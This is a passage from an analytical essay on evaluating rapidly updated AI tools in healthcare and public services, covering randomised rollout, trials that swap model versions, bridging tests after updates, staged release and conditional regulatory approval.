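| Wait for another country's study, then adopt the tool if it helps | 1,176 |
| Give the tool to a random half of clinics during the study, then adopt it everywhere if it helps | 1,320 |

The random rollout does best because half the patients get the probable benefit immediately and the service still finds out whether the tool works. A service that can't afford the tool for every clinic at once loses little by choosing the first clinics at random.

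These figures assume that the study's result stays valid for all five years. If the service expects to replace the tool sooner, it has less time to benefit from the result. Waiting is better than immediate adoption only if the result stays useful for more than two years after the study ends, and the random rollout is better than immediate adoption only if the result stays useful for more than one. With a new model every eight months, a result has to remain valid through three replacements to last two years. The argument about delay therefore depends heavily on whether evidence about one version applies to the next.

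### People who won't wait

A hospital can postpone buying a chatbot, but its patients and some of its staff will use one anyway. About a third of American adults already use chatbots for health. In *LNU*, the law firm said it had banned AI, but invented cases still reached the court. If a hospital waits, people may therefore end up using a consumer product that nobody at the hospital has tested or can monitor.

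This is a good reason to test the products people already use and to offer staff a supervised alternative for low-risk work, but not to lower the standard for high-stakes uses. When a hospital adopts a tool, staff and patients reasonably assume that someone has checked it, and they may rely on it more than on a chatbot they found themselves. Popularity doesn't show that a tool works. The health workers in Kano nearly always thought the model had helped, but doctors who saw the same patients found little improvement.

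The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that adoption in safety-critical fields is rightly slow, because an organisation can adopt a tool only as fast as it can find out whether the tool is safe. Performance in development is a poor guide to that. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, one of their examples, looked accurate in the company's own validation but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts.

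Their account fits what doctors have adopted so far, since more doctors use AI for reading and paperwork than for diagnosis. It fits patients and pupils less well, because they can use a chatbot at home without an institution's approval.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a related "evidence dilemma" for governments. Models improve rapidly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Governments that act too early may entrench ineffective measures, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

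When Bengio and colleagues discuss the need to act on incomplete evidence, they mean intervening to manage risks, and they make no specific policy recommendations. People sometimes cite this need as a reason to adopt AI sooner, but it is at least as good a reason for precautions that a government can revise, such as requiring companies to report incidents. A school that lets a model decide who enters an advanced class is also acting on incomplete evidence, and it can't undo a wrong placement once the year is over.

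### A trial that outlasts its model

A trial may still be useful after its first model is no longer available if researchers treat the model as a replaceable part, as Bin Tareaf and colleagues recommend. In the timeline below, a developer replaces its model every eight months. Researchers enrol patients at a steady rate for 18 months and publish six months later.

| Month | Newest model | If the researchers keep one model | If they replace the model |
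|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | Start with A | Start with A |
| 8 | B | Continue with A | Test B for a month, then switch |
| 16 | C | Continue with A | Test C for a month, then switch |
| 18 | C | Enrol the last patient | Enrol the last patient |
| 24 | D | Publish results for A | Publish results for A, B and C together |

If the researchers keep one model, they publish results for a product three versions old. Replacing it lets them learn how well the whole service, including the screen, alerts and staff training, works with whichever model is current. Of 9,000 patients, about 4,500 would take part under A, 4,000 under B and 500 under C.

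This design assumes that the versions are similar enough for their average result to be informative. If treatment fails for 2% of patients, it will fail for about ten of the 500 patients under C, too few to show whether C is safe. Even with two versions and equal numbers of patients under each, detecting a difference between them as large as the tool's overall effect takes about four times as many patients as detecting the effect itself. The results also don't cover D, which is released as they are published.

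Researchers can take simpler steps to make their trials more current, such as choosing the newest model when they register the trial and publishing faster. Penda enrolled nearly 9,700 patients in about three months, but the results came out the following year. Researchers can also report exactly which version they tested. Only half of the randomised trials that Bin Tareaf and colleagues examined gave a version or similar detail in the title or abstract, compared with 83% of studies that compared models. Some trials may give it in the full text.

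### A short test after each update

The month of testing before each switch is a bridging test, which checks whether results for one version still apply to the next. Regulators accept similar reasoning for seasonal flu vaccines, letting manufacturers change the strains in most years without a new trial of whether each version prevents illness.

A hospital could run the same cases through both versions and count severe errors, and it might want to rule out an increase of more than one percentage point. If the versions are equally good and their results differ on 4% of cases, the hospital needs about 2,500 cases for an 80% chance of ruling this out at the usual 5% error level. A model could grade the results first, and doctors would then read the 100 or so cases where the two versions got different verdicts. The doctors would still miss any error that the grader overlooked in both versions.

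A bridging test assumes that the results of a short test track the outcome people care about. Scientists have studied the link between antibodies and protection from flu for decades. No comparable measure exists for chatbots, and in Bean and colleagues' study neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how real users would do. A bridging test for a patient-facing tool should therefore include some real users. Bridging tests also work better for a small update than for a new model with added abilities, such as browsing the web, remembering past conversations or taking new kinds of action.

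### Staged release and conditional approval

A deployer can also release a new version to a few users first. Suppose a network of clinics uses a tool 20,000 times a month, and an update introduces a severe error in one use in 1,000. Releasing it to everyone at once would cause about 20 severe errors in the first month. If only 1% of uses go to the new version, the month will probably pass without a severe error, and the clinics will learn little. At 10%, they can expect about two severe errors and have an 86% chance of at least one, so they have a good chance of discovering the fault while it affects few patients.

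Staged release works only if someone notices the errors quickly and the first users resemble the rest. A fault that affects only children won't appear if the first clinics treat only adults. Slow harms, such as a stroke after years of undertreated blood pressure, won't appear during the partial release. Staging also takes time. After a month of bridging tests and two months of partial release, the clinics would use the new version fully for five months before its successor arrived.

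Regulators could accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Ong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models*, argue that the varied outputs and broad functions of generative AI models strain existing medical device rules, including the approach that follows a product through its whole life. They recommend adaptive policies and regulatory sandboxes, which let developers test products in real settings under a regulator's supervision.

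Such a bargain depends on companies monitoring their products after they go on sale. Drug companies have often been late with the follow-up trials they owed after an early FDA approval. A regulator could give each permission an expiry date, so that the company loses access to the market if it doesn't produce the evidence. The Brussels hospital is another warning, since users rated fewer than 1% of its assistant's answers.

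Monitoring also can't undo some harms. Conditional approval is reasonable for a tool that writes discharge summaries if a doctor has time to check them, because she can catch many of the errors that the developer didn't find before launch. It is much harder to justify for a tool that tells tenants their eviction deadlines, because a family may lose its home before anyone notices a fault.
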